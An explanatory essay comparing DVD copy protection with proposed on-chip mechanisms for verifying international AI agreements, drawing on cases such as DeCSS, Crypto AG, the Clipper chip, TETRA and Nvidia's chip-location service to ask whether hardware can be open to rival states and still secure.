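# Copy protection and treaty verification: can hardware be open to rival states and still secure?

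## Copy protection and verification hardware: the background

Digital rights management (DRM) is technical copy protection, such as the lock on a DVD, that lets a device play or run content only as the rights holder permits. Researchers have recently proposed building partly similar technology into the chips that train artificial intelligence, so that rival states could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. Copy protection and treaty verification share a good deal of engineering but differ in who must approve the design.

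### A disc player with a key inside

In the early 1990s American film studios considered selling films on digital discs but hesitated, because a digital copy is as good as the original and could be sent anywhere over the internet. They adopted an encryption scheme called the Content Scramble System (CSS). *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (Newman, 2001), a United States appeals court opinion, explains how it works. The studio scrambles the film before pressing the disc. Every licensed player contains a set of secret numbers, called player keys, and the method for using them. A player with a valid key unscrambles the film and shows it on the screen, but gives the viewer no way to save the unscrambled version. A machine without a key can read only scrambled data from the disc.

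Two electronics companies, Toshiba and Matsushita, developed CSS, according to the Supreme Court of California's *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003). In October 1996, the film, computer and consumer electronics industries began licensing it to manufacturers, who had to keep the keys and algorithms confidential. Those industries later set up the DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA) to run the licensing. Its certificate of incorporation, as summarized in *Realnetworks, Inc. v. Dvd Copy Control Ass'n*, provides for five directors from film companies, three from electronics makers, three from computer makers and one "at large", but reserves no seat for people who buy players.

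CSS restrains the people who use DVD players. According to DVD CCA's *Frequently Asked Questions and Answers*, no licensed product may let a user switch the protection off. The same page defends regional coding, which stops a player from showing discs sold in another part of the world, by saying that studios release films at different times in different places. That restriction has little to do with copying. DVD CCA's home page describes CSS as a technology that manufacturers could deploy "effectively and invisibly", which suggests that DVD CCA expected buyers to give it little thought.

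When the protection failed, the studios bore the loss. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager working with two people he had met online, reverse-engineered a licensed software player, recovered the keys and wrote DeCSS, a program that removed the protection. Hundreds of websites soon offered it. According to Newman, the trial court found that the studios now faced a real threat of piracy and the cost of developing new safeguards, although it had only indirect evidence that DeCSS had led to actual piracy. The studios could, however, turn to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress had passed in 1998 and which prohibits trafficking in such tools. They used it to win an injunction against Eric Corley, who had published DeCSS on the website of his hacker magazine, *2600*.

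One dispute in that lawsuit bears on whether a protected device can have an open design. In its brief, 2600 argued that the confidentiality terms of the CSS license made an authorized open-source player impossible. Asked about Linux, the open-source operating system, DVD CCA says that any manufacturer may apply for a license, and it points to a company that was selling a licensed Linux player. Both claims can be true, because a firm could sell a player for Linux without being allowed to publish how it worked.

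### Why chips are a place to check

An AI accelerator is a data-center chip built for the calculations used to train and run AI models. Developers of the most capable models need very large numbers of these chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one such developer using more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

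Frontier AI's need for computation is the main reason for trying to verify AI agreements through hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists who do not speak for the United Nations, explains why. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of computation, and the amount has roughly doubled every six months over a decade. A large cluster of chips occupies a building and draws a lot of power, so it is harder to hide than data or an algorithm, which anyone can copy across a border unseen. Computation can also be counted, so a treaty can specify an amount. A single company, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so relatively few firms would have to cooperate.

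The last of these points is weaker than the others because it describes the present market, which may change. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also observes that chips are a contested subject because they are easy to withhold, and some countries already enforce export controls on them. A state subject to those controls has reason to be wary of any new device that its rivals want to attach to its chips.

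Some checks don't require any mechanism inside the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists several, including inspectors and cameras in chip factories and paperwork that tracks each component through the supply chain. Such measures can establish how many chips exist and where they went, but they provide much less evidence of what the chips computed.

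A hardware-enabled mechanism is meant to fill that gap. The term covers any function in or beside an AI accelerator that reports on or limits its use. O'Gara and colleagues include network cards and switches as well as accelerators, and note that some mechanisms may need only new firmware (the low-level software that runs a device) on existing chips.

A reporting mechanism could measure how much computation a chip has done, how many other chips it is connected to, roughly where it is, and which software it is running. An enforcement mechanism could also stop the chip. O'Gara and colleagues describe a license that expires after a set amount of computation, so the owner has to get another from a regulator. They also describe a cap on the number of chips that can exchange data at high speed, which would block very large jobs without affecting small ones. Location could be used for either reporting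 or enforcement. A regulator might only want to know that a chip has not been smuggled, or it might want the chip to shut down in a prohibited country.

Much of this technology is already in ordinary products. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives examples: an iPhone blocks unauthorized applications, Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers, and many multiplayer games rely on a security chip to catch cheats. Under a treaty, the attacker would be a government with physical access to the hardware, and CNAS says companies do not usually design the commercial versions to withstand well-resourced attackers with that access.

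### State A checks a data center in state B

Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree that neither will train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the level above which a 2023 United States executive order required developers to report training. State B has a data center with 100,000 accelerators, and state A wants to verify that B is complying. B is the host, the party that submits its chips, facility or weapon to the check. A is the inspector, the party that relies on the result. A real agreement between rivals would presumably also make A the host for its own data centers, but one direction is enough to illustrate the roles.

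The quantity that A cares about is simple to write down:

total operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of training

If each of B's chips sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second (an illustrative figure), the whole data center performs 4 × 10¹⁹ and would reach the limit in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Running continuously for a year, it could perform more than twelve times the permitted number of operations.

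So A learns very little from the existence of the building. B may be using it legitimately to run finished models for its citizens, which takes the same chips and also keeps them busy around the clock. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), allows countries to keep running existing services such as ChatGPT if they accept continuous on-site verification of how they use their chips. Its possible tools include a limit on the speed of the connections between chips, since large-scale training needs faster links than much ordinary use does.

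Attestation is meant to let A get a figure from the chip instead of asking B, which might lie. An attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the software it is running, and it can include other measurements. In the process O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chip generates two mathematically linked keys before any monitoring starts. The private key stays inside the chip, and A receives the public key. While the chip works, a meter counts its activity, and a walled-off part of the processor collects the count along with a record of the firmware in use. The chip then signs those measurements with the private key. A tests the signature with the public key, and the test fails if someone in B has altered even a single digit along the way.

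The statement that A receives need not reveal much. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that would pool their measurements and certify only that a model took less than an agreed amount of computation, without disclosing the exact total or any technical detail of the model. This matters because B would be unlikely to accept a monitoring device that also exposed its best research.

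A valid signature, however, shows only that the measurements came from something that holds the private key. The meter could still count incorrectly, and B could have left some of its chips undeclared. If B attests for 50,000 accelerators and trains on 100,000, the true total is double the reported one. For this reason, O'Gara and colleagues treat verifying how a cluster is connected as a separate problem.

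A's test also depends on the private key staying inside the chip. The key is part of the root of trust, the small component on which a device's other security claims rest. If B's engineers copied the key, they could sign any number they liked on any computer. A's test would pass every time, and safeguards elsewhere in the system would not help A notice.

This is why there is interest in a secure enclosure, a physical casing that resists tampering, reveals it, or disables the device when it occurs. In Petrie and colleagues' proposed design, the casing surrounds both the accelerator and a small processor that monitors it. An attempt to get inside erases the secrets, including the signing key, and can optionally destroy the accelerator by blowing tiny fuses on it. The chip can then no longer produce a valid signature, and A would see that reports from it had stopped. CNAS suggests that a weaker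 casing, which only shows indelible signs of tampering, could be enough where inspectors can visit from time to time.

### Where the comparison with DRM holds and where it stops

People cite DRM as a precedent for verification hardware because both require a device to obey rules while in the hands of someone who may want to break them. The buyer keeps the DVD player at home, and State B keeps the accelerators in its own building, with its own guards and engineers, so the secret that protects the system is within physical reach of someone with a motive to extract it. Enforcement is also similar, and CNAS likens an operating license for a chip to the product license that unlocks proprietary software. Opponents of on-chip controls make the comparison too. *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, a 2024 opinion article, cites DRM as a warning, arguing that it locked consumers in to particular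 providers.

Three amateurs recovered the keys to CSS less than three years after licensing began, and a state could put vastly more money and talent into such an attack. But the player they took apart was software on an ordinary computer, with no physical casing to protect the keys. The episode is good evidence that a secret distributed in thousands of consumer products tends to leak, but much weaker evidence about a hardened chip in a data center that inspectors can visit.

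The more important difference is whose consent each system requires. A DRM vendor had to convince the studios that their films were safe, and it needed customers to like the films enough to buy the players. Customers did not have to agree that the design was trustworthy, and the licensing terms would have kept them from finding out whether it was. CSS sold well under these conditions.

State B has much more leverage than a customer in an electronics shop because it can refuse to sign. Before it lets the device into its data centers, it will want to be sure there is no backdoor, meaning a hidden function or weakness that gives one party access or control the others did not agree to. B might fear that the device sends A more than the agreed figure, or that A could use it to switch off the whole data center. A fears that B has secretly rigged the device to report whatever suits B. Each side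 therefore needs its own means of checking the device. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls for multilateral auditing of both hardware and software. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) propose making the design fully open source so that outside auditors can look for backdoors, and they want the same device to withstand tampering by states.

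Those two wishes seem to conflict. The drawings that reassure B's auditors will also reach whichever team in B is assigned to defeat the device. Experts disagree widely about whether anyone can build such a device. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. No agreement like the one A and B have signed is in force between real states, so nobody has yet had to test, with AI chips, whether a design can be open to both the host and the inspector and still be secure against each of them.

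## What mutual verifiability requires

Mutual verifiability means that the host and the inspector can each check, by their own means, that a device meets their requirements. Checking independently is the demanding part, since one state's assurance that the device is sound is worth very little to the other.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review made mutually verifiable arms control a strategic goal. The paper's example is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside but carried different warheads, so inspectors needed a physical measurement that trained experts could validate independently. An AI chip is harder for two sides to agree on, because the measuring instrument is itself a complicated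 computer, probably made by one of them.

### Four demands

For a device in B's data center, mutual verifiability comes down to this:

1. Authentication: A, the inspector, can assure itself that the equipment works as agreed and that its result is genuine.
2. Certification: B, the host, can assure itself that the equipment is safe and reveals nothing beyond the agreed result.
3. No hidden control: neither state has an undisclosed way to disable the device or change what it does.
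4. Evidence for others: a third state, C, can check the result without having to trust A or B.

The first two terms come from arms control. A device can meet some of these demands and fail the others. Cameras in every room of the data center might satisfy A, but they would expose B's research. If B just reported its own total, its secrets would be safe, but A would have no way to check it. A meter could be accurate and protect B's secrets, yet contain a way for A to shut down B's chips just before a crisis.

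The third demand rules out only hidden control. A and B could still openly agree to a switch that stops the chips when a license runs out. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, originated the concept behind the chips that Petrie and colleagues propose, and in *flexHEG*, a talk on the concept, he distinguishes three kinds of trust. He says the hardware's owner must be able to trust that it won't help anyone secretly read or alter the owner's data. The governing authority must be able to trust the limits on what the chips may compute, even if a foreign government is covertly helping the owner. The owner also needs to know that the authority has no "secret lever" for stopping computations outside the disclosed policies.

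Davidad adds the severe condition that the owner's protection must hold regardless of future firmware updates. If an update can change what the device sends out, B can infer little about the device in March from a careful inspection in January.

The fourth demand matters when one state accuses the other of a violation. Suppose a report from the data center puts B over the limit. A announces a violation, and B replies that A rigged the device. Other governments must then decide whether to impose sanctions, and if C cannot test the evidence, it will probably side with whichever state it already favored. A cannot settle the argument by publishing everything the device recorded, because B agreed to reveal only the total. Two states could sign an agreement without meeting this demand, since either could withdraw if it suspected cheating, but the prospect of wider penalties would then do much less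 to deter violations.

### Weaker kinds of assurance

A system can be transparent without being mutually verifiable. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI accelerators, offers a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence, which uses an agent, a small program that customers install to collect data about their chips. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code, and customers can read it or save a sample of the output to see what the agent gathers. This helps, but customers cannot tell from the agent's code what the chip itself does or what happens on Nvidia's servers once the data arrives.

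Approval by a laboratory has a different weakness, which is that a rival state may not trust the laboratory. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recommends an independent review of chip-level controls by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body. CSIS expects the review to help produce requirements that are "widely trusted". American companies and allied governments may trust them, but a rival government has no more reason to accept NIST's approval than Washington would have to accept approval from a laboratory in Beijing, however skilled the staff. Each state could send its own laboratory instead, but then both laboratories would need access to the actual devices.

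### Vendor attestation, step by step

In vendor attestation, the company that makes the chip vouches for it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that many AI chips can already sign data, but that it is unclear how well they would withstand an adversary, so an agreement might need new chips.

In a typical scheme, each chip receives or generates its own private key during manufacture, and the vendor signs a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. Later, in the data center, the chip signs its measurements with that private key, as in A's check on B. Each measurement is usually a digest, a short string of digits that the chip calculates from its firmware and that changes if anyone alters the firmware.

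In Fleet Intelligence, the agent collects the signed measurements and sends them to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service. This service compares them with reference values that Nvidia generates when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. The checks run daily or on demand, and they work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The rule for passing is roughly:

pass = (the vendor certified the chip's key) and (that key signed the measurement) and (the measurement matches the vendor's reference value)

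Every part of this rule depends on the vendor, which issued the certificate, designed the chip that signs, and supplied the reference value. A bank that rents chips will usually accept that, because it was going to trust the vendor anyway. Rival states are in a different position, because a government may be able to compel a company within its jurisdiction to cooperate, perhaps in secret. The vendor's location therefore determines which demands fail.

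| Demand | Vendor in the inspector's country | Vendor in the host's country |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authentication | Largely met, if the host cannot extract the key | Fails: the vendor could vouch for false reports |
| Certification | Fails: the chip could reveal more than the host agreed to | Largely met |
| No hidden control | Fails for the host | Fails for the inspector |
| Evidence for others | Fails: the inspector could invent a violation | Fails: the host could invent compliance |

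"Fails" here means that a state has no independent way to check. The vendor may be behaving impeccably, but the state cannot find out.

A reciprocal agreement makes the problem worse. Suppose that both states use chips from a vendor in A. In its own data centers, B has to worry about what the chips might reveal and whether A can switch them off. When B inspects A's data centers, it receives reports that a company subject to A's laws has vouched for. If each state used chips from its own vendor instead, it would trust the chips in its own data centers but couldn't authenticate the reports it received from the other state's.

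B has some defenses because it controls the building. Davidad wants the core functions of his proposed chips to work in a data center where data can physically flow in but not out. B could then read each report before passing it to A, which would greatly reduce the risk of a leak. This arrangement would protect much less against a hidden shutdown command, because the command travels inward.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for any check that runs on the chip. If both states generated the signing key together, the vendor would no longer have sole control over certificates, but someone would still have to design and build the chip that holds the key. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes network equipment that contains no individual processor that both states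 have to trust. It does so partly because a survey by Ilhan and colleagues found that no single technique for checking a chip's design and fabrication is sufficient against a highly capable adversary.

### Crypto AG and the neutral vendor

Buying from a vendor in a neutral country does not guarantee that the hardware is trustworthy. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments during the Cold War and afterwards. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company, and they had it supply many customers with machines whose encryption the agencies could break. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. The public learned the full story in February 2020, when *The Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF reported on the agencies' internal histories.

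The machines encrypted and decrypted messages correctly, so a customer who tested only that would have found nothing wrong. Customers lacked certification, the assurance that the equipment did not also leak information. They relied instead on Switzerland's neutrality, which was poor evidence because a company's location does not show who owns it. The Soviet Union and China, which had the most to fear from Western intelligence, never became customers.

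The Crypto AG case shows that a buyer can correctly suspect a foreign vendor for decades without being able to prove it. The company relied on secret algorithms and on customers who often lacked the expertise to analyze them, and an open design would have made the deception harder to sustain. The case doesn't prove that every vendor backed by a powerful government deceives its customers.

### The H20 dispute

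In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. According to CSIS, the regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could track users' locations or be disabled remotely. Weeks earlier, the Trump administration had reversed a restriction on selling the H20 to China.

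Nvidia denied the allegation and repeated the denial in August. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) attributes the second denial to David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in kill switch would help hackers and destroy confidence in American technology. It compares such a switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

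The commercial argument is a good one, because a company that sells to hospitals and governments around the world would lose a great deal if someone found a backdoor. But such a company could issue the same denial if a backdoor existed, and Crypto AG also had strong commercial reasons to deny everything. Nvidia's post mentions "independent validation" without naming a validator whom China might accept. The accusation, as CSIS describes it, was no easier to check, because it rested on claims about what the chips could do, and CSIS mentions no backdoor that the regulator had found. The accusation was also useful to Beijing whether or not it was true, since Beijing promotes domestic chips as an alternative to American ones. A third state could not have settled the dispute from either party's statements.

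### A location check that became compulsory

In December 2025 news organizations reported that Nvidia had built software to estimate where its chips are. TRT World describes an optional update that measures the communication delay between a chip and servers run by Nvidia. The physics behind this is simple, because a signal cannot travel faster than light:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

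Light travels about 200,000 kilometers a second in optical fiber, so if a chip's signed reply arrives over fiber a hundredth of a second after a server sends its request, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers from the server. Delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is. A nearby server can therefore still give useful evidence, although critics cited by CSIS object that a state could fool the test by adding artificial delays. The evidence is sound only if the key is in the chip and whoever reads the evidence can trust the server.

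Nvidia stressed in its announcement that the service was opt-in, that customers would install it themselves, and that it could read data from a chip but not change its settings. Beijing was not reassured, and TRT World reported that China's cybersecurity regulator had questioned Nvidia about whether such features could give the United States access to secure systems.

The service became Fleet Intelligence, and during 2026 Nvidia reportedly began to require it of companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official cloud partners. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that participation otherwise remained voluntary and that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer. On November 30, 2026, the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face Congress, Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory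 for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in renting out its chips) outside the United States. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and that the US Commerce Department uses its records in audits.

Nvidia hid none of this, and lawmakers were pressing it to explain how its most advanced chips had reached China. But a cloud company in Malaysia that read the first announcement would have learned that the service was optional and monitored the health of its chips. Within a year, the service was a condition of doing business and a source of evidence for a foreign government. The company could not have foreseen that change by reading the agent's source code, because the change was in Nvidia's policy.

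### Export enforcement needs only one side's trust

The US Congress may soon require some form of chip tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS, that version gave exporters 180 days to add location verification to advanced AI chips and ordered a study of further measures, such as protection against tampering. It did not mandate kill switches, and it prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process.

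The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose writer disclaims any legal expertise, quotes the text. The committee's version allows up to a year and defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include periodic on-site audits instead of anything in the chip. Rehman objects that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because a company that expects auditors can move incriminating equipment first.

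The bill was close to passing in early December 2026 but was not yet law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on December 3 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include it in the annual defense bill. Her sources were people familiar with private negotiations. Congress still had to pass the defense bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

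The Act is a tool of export enforcement. The United States wants to know whether its chips have gone somewhere it prohibits, so it needs authentication that the location report is genuine. It does not need China's agreement or have to let Chinese engineers examine the mechanism. Having a vendor under American law helps, because the government can order it to cooperate.

A reciprocal agreement could use much the same technology but would need far more trust. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) outlines a hypothetical one. Each state would ensure that the advanced AI chips on its territory had certain features, including a unique identifier, and would tell an international organization where the chips were. Inspectors would look for large numbers of chips that were at undeclared sites or lacked the required features. Location reports would still be useful,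 but each state would have to accept the device that reported on its own chips, and would expect equally good reports about its rival's.

Countries enforcing export controls can't ignore the host entirely, because customers can buy elsewhere. CSIS warns that tracking requirements may drive foreign buyers toward suppliers that seem more neutral. It cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s US initiative for encryption devices with built-in government access. The government disclosed that access, and foreign companies responded by selling alternatives without it. Buyers therefore exert some pressure for certification, but only weakly while one country's companies make the best chips.

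### What DRM did face

DRM faced some demand for mutual verifiability because the companies behind it distrusted one another, although it faced none in its relationship with viewers. A film studio had reason to fear that an electronics company would cut corners on security, since weak protection costs the manufacturer little and may even help sell players. Manufacturers did not want Hollywood to dictate the design of their products. The division of seats on DVD CCA's board among the film, electronics and computer industries reflects a compromise between these interests.

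Licensing bodies managed the distrust with contracts. Manufacturers signed licenses with robustness rules, which set out how well a product had to resist attack. The rules for AACS, the protection scheme on Blu-ray discs, are typical. The protection must withstand widely available tools, such as screwdrivers and soldering irons, and professional equipment should defeat it only with difficulty. If a player's keys leaked, the licensing body could revoke them so that new discs would not play on it. In 2007 hackers obtained keys from WinDVD, a software player, and AACS's licensing body revoked them, so owners had to install an update before they could watch new releases.

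When companies disagreed about what a license allowed, they went to court. RealNetworks, an American software company, signed the CSS license and then sold RealDVD, a program that saved copies of DVDs to a computer's hard drive. The studios and DVD CCA argued that the license prohibited this, and in 2009 a federal court in California ordered RealNetworks to stop selling it. The court could examine confidential specifications without publishing them, compel witnesses to testify, and punish a company that disobeyed.

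No court has that power over two rival states. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and it cannot enforce its judgments. When it ruled for Nicaragua against the United States in 1986, the United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. A studio can claim damages for lost sales, but compensation may be useless to a state that discovers too late that its rival has secretly trained a decisive military AI.

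Key revocation is also poorly suited to a treaty between rival states. In copy protection, a manufacturer accepted revocation as a commercial risk in a contract and could challenge it in court. If A could revoke the keys that B's accelerators depend on, A could shut down B's data centers, and B would have nobody to appeal to.

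## Secret keys and secret designs

How much an open design helps an attacker depends on what the device's security relies on. Cryptographers have argued about this since the nineteenth century. Most want a system's only secret to be a small key, so that the system stays secure even if an attacker learns everything else about it.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, set out six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883). The famous one is that the system must not need secrecy and can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, which is that the security of a cryptosystem must lie only in the choice of its keys, and everything else, including the algorithm, should be considered public knowledge.

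Kerckhoffs objected to secret equipment. The French army of his day relied on a code dictionary, and he pointed out that if many officers carried a copy, the enemy might capture one in any engagement. An army can't replace every dictionary in the field as quickly as it can change a key. He wanted the War Ministry to accept only a method that its schools could teach openly and that neighboring countries were free to copy.

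He also thought officers should learn to break ciphers. He wrote that during the Russo-Turkish war the ministry received an enciphered dispatch on a Sunday, when the head of the cipher office was away. The minister asked a staff officer to try to read it without the key, and the officer did so within a few hours.

Kerckhoffs's principle tells a designer to assume that the enemy knows the system. It doesn't require the designer to publish anything, though people sometimes overstate it. The principle also works badly unless the correspondents can change the key whenever they like, which is another of his six requirements. Gantmann and Akhawe observe in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that readers often forget this requirement. It matters for hardware because a key fixed inside a chip is almost as hard to replace as an army's code dictionary.

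A secret key can be enough to protect a cipher because each added binary digit doubles the number of possible keys. Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993), in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, estimated how long it would take to try every key of an American government cipher. Its keys had 80 binary digits, which gives 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, possibilities. A hypothetical machine with 100,000 processors, each trying 100,000 keys a second, would need about four million years, even if its owner knew the cipher completely.

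### Why copy protection hid its designs

Kerckhoffs was thinking of officers who trusted each other and an enemy who intercepted their messages. In copy protection, the viewer is both the recipient and the adversary, and owns the player that holds the key. Revealing the design is no longer harmless, because the viewer can learn from it where the key is and how it is protected.

So vendors kept the design secret too. They could hardly expect the secret to last forever, but a film earns much of its money soon after release, so even a delay was useful. They could also use the law to prolong it. Ross Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), gives the example of Sony's PlayStation 2, which used chips to reject memory cartridges made by competitors. The chips also contained the CSS algorithm, so anyone who reverse-engineered them risked being accused of circumventing copyright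 protection.

A device in B's data center has the same problem. Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't solve it, so the device also needs physical protection. But delay helps A much less than it helps a studio, because A needs accurate reports for as long as the agreement lasts.

### Five systems, open and closed

Within weeks of the release of DeCSS in 1999, the programmer Frank Stevenson published an analysis showing that the CSS cipher was so weak that attackers did not need a stolen player key. A public review before the launch would probably have caught the weakness. It would not have protected the system, though, because Johansen's team could have taken the keys from a software player even if the cipher had been perfect.

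High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which Intel developed, encrypts the signal between a player and a television. Intel published the specification in 2000. In 2001 Scott Crosby and four colleagues showed that, because of the way HDCP generated keys, anyone who collected the keys of about 40 devices could calculate the master key behind all of them. Niels Ferguson, a Dutch cryptographer, said he had also found a way to break the system but would not publish it for fear of American copyright law. Manufacturers went on selling HDCP equipment. In September 2010 someone anonymously posted the master key online, and Intel confirmed that it worked.

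Outside reviewers quickly found a flaw in HDCP, but this made little difference because companies had already committed to the design. Someone later posted the master key, but the public never learned how that person had obtained it, so it is unclear whether the published flaw led to the leak.

The Clipper chip is closer to the treaty problem because its designers wanted outsiders to trust a secret cipher. The US National Security Agency (NSA) designed the cipher, Skipjack, and the government classified it. At the start of each conversation, a Clipper chip sent a Law Enforcement Access Field, a block of data from which the government could recover the conversation's key. To address suspicions, the government invited five outside experts to examine Skipjack and report publicly.

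The five met for three days in June 1993 and three in July, and finished their report on July 28. Brickell and colleagues admitted that an evaluation on the scale of the NSA's own would have taken many years of work, so they mainly reviewed how the NSA had tested the cipher and ran some tests themselves with help from NSA staff. They found no significant risk of a shortcut attack and concluded that the cipher's strength did not depend on its secrecy. The secrecy instead protected the NSA's design techniques and stopped manufacturers from building compatible devices that left out the government's access.

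The reviewers deferred their verdict on the rest of the system, which turned out to have a flaw. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, obtained a sample device from the NSA and permission to publish what he learned. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls testing how the chip enforced the access field. The check on the field was too short, so a user could pass it with data that was useless to the government and still use the strong cipher. Blaze found this in 1994 without seeing Skipjack. NIST (1994) replied that the system still met its basic design objective. Dorothy Denning, one of the five reviewers, said she did not think the flaw undermined Clipper, according to a news report reposted on the Cypherpunks mailing list.

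The government declassified Skipjack on June 24, 1998. In *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm*, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) dated their first notes the next day, after several hours of analysis. Within a year, three of them had published an attack on a version with 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds. The full cipher held, so the invited reviewers had been right, but few people would have guessed from their report that an attack could come so close.

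Clipper therefore gives some support to invited review but also shows its limits. The reviewers were competent and apparently honest, but they had little time and reported on only one component. The classification also barred foreign nationals, which in a treaty would exclude the experts whom B trusts. Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even without the secrecy, because it required expensive hardware and a central database of keys that spies would want to steal.

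Police forces, armies and utilities use TETRA, a European radio standard. According to Crypto Museum's *TETRA:BURST* (2023), critical infrastructure in more than 100 countries uses it. The standard is public, but until 2023 its ciphers were available only to approved parties that signed strict confidentiality agreements. Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023), in *All cops are broadcasting*, recovered the ciphers by reverse-engineering an ordinary Motorola radio. They found five serious vulnerabilities. One of these is a deliberate weakening of a cipher, which is obvious to anyone who knows the algorithm.

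The researchers spent more than a year warning those affected before they published in the summer of 2023, and that November the European standards body, ETSI, announced that it would publish the ciphers itself. One of the worst flaws did not require knowledge of the secret ciphers, and Meijer and colleagues speculate that the general air of secrecy had discouraged anyone from looking. TETRA is strong evidence that a secret distributed in millions of radios will eventually come out, and that legitimate users may be the last to hear of a problem. There is less evidence about what hostile states did with the secret. Meijer and colleagues think these states probably had the ciphers already, but do not prove it.

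The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is a major success of open design. In 1997 NIST invited cryptographers anywhere in the world to submit a replacement for its aging standard cipher. Fifteen designs entered the competition, and each team had a strong incentive to find and publish flaws in the others' entries. NIST chose a design by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. In 2003 the US government approved this foreign design for top-secret information because its own experts could examine all of it.

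AES was an easier problem than a treaty device. A cipher is a short piece of mathematics, so a suspicious government can write its own version without using anyone else's hardware. AES also doesn't have to hide a key from the computer's owner. Even so, China and Russia use their own national ciphers for much official work, though industrial policy and pride may explain this as much as any doubt about the mathematics.

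These five cases are not a fair sample, because secret systems become famous mostly when someone breaks them. A better test would compare open and closed versions of the same product, and Anderson called for such studies.

### Anderson's model

Anderson asked whether openness should make any difference in theory. He concluded that under ideal conditions it should not, which annoyed people on both sides.

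He starts from how testing works. Every flaw has its own rate of discovery, Eᵢ, and the probability that testers have missed it after time t is e^(−Eᵢt). The obvious flaws turn up early and the obscure ones linger. After a long period of testing and repair, the remaining flaws add up to roughly

failure rate ≈ K ÷ t

where K depends on the quality of the original work. Reliability therefore improves slowly. A system that should run for 10,000 hours between failures needs about 10,000 hours of testing.

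Suppose that K is 1 and that testers spend 10,000 hours on an open design. The failure rate is then 1 in 10,000 per hour, so an attacker will need about 10,000 hours to find a flaw. Now suppose that the design is secret, and that this makes every flaw five times harder to find. The testers' 10,000 hours achieve only what 2,000 would on the open design. They leave more flaws behind, and someone with the design would find one in about 2,000 hours. But the attacker doesn't have the design either, so he works five times more slowly and again needs about 10,000 hours.

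Anderson lists the assumptions behind this result in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. There must be enough flaws for statistics to apply, the flaws must be independent, people must find them at random, and someone must fix each one immediately. He presents the theorem mainly as a way to find the interesting cases, where an assumption fails.

Publishing a huge, messy design doesn't remove the attacker's advantage when the design has many flaws that are each hard to find. If a system has a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average, an attacker who needs only one will find it in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, but has only a 0.1% chance of having found the one that the attacker uses. A device that both states must trust should therefore be small enough to have few flaws.

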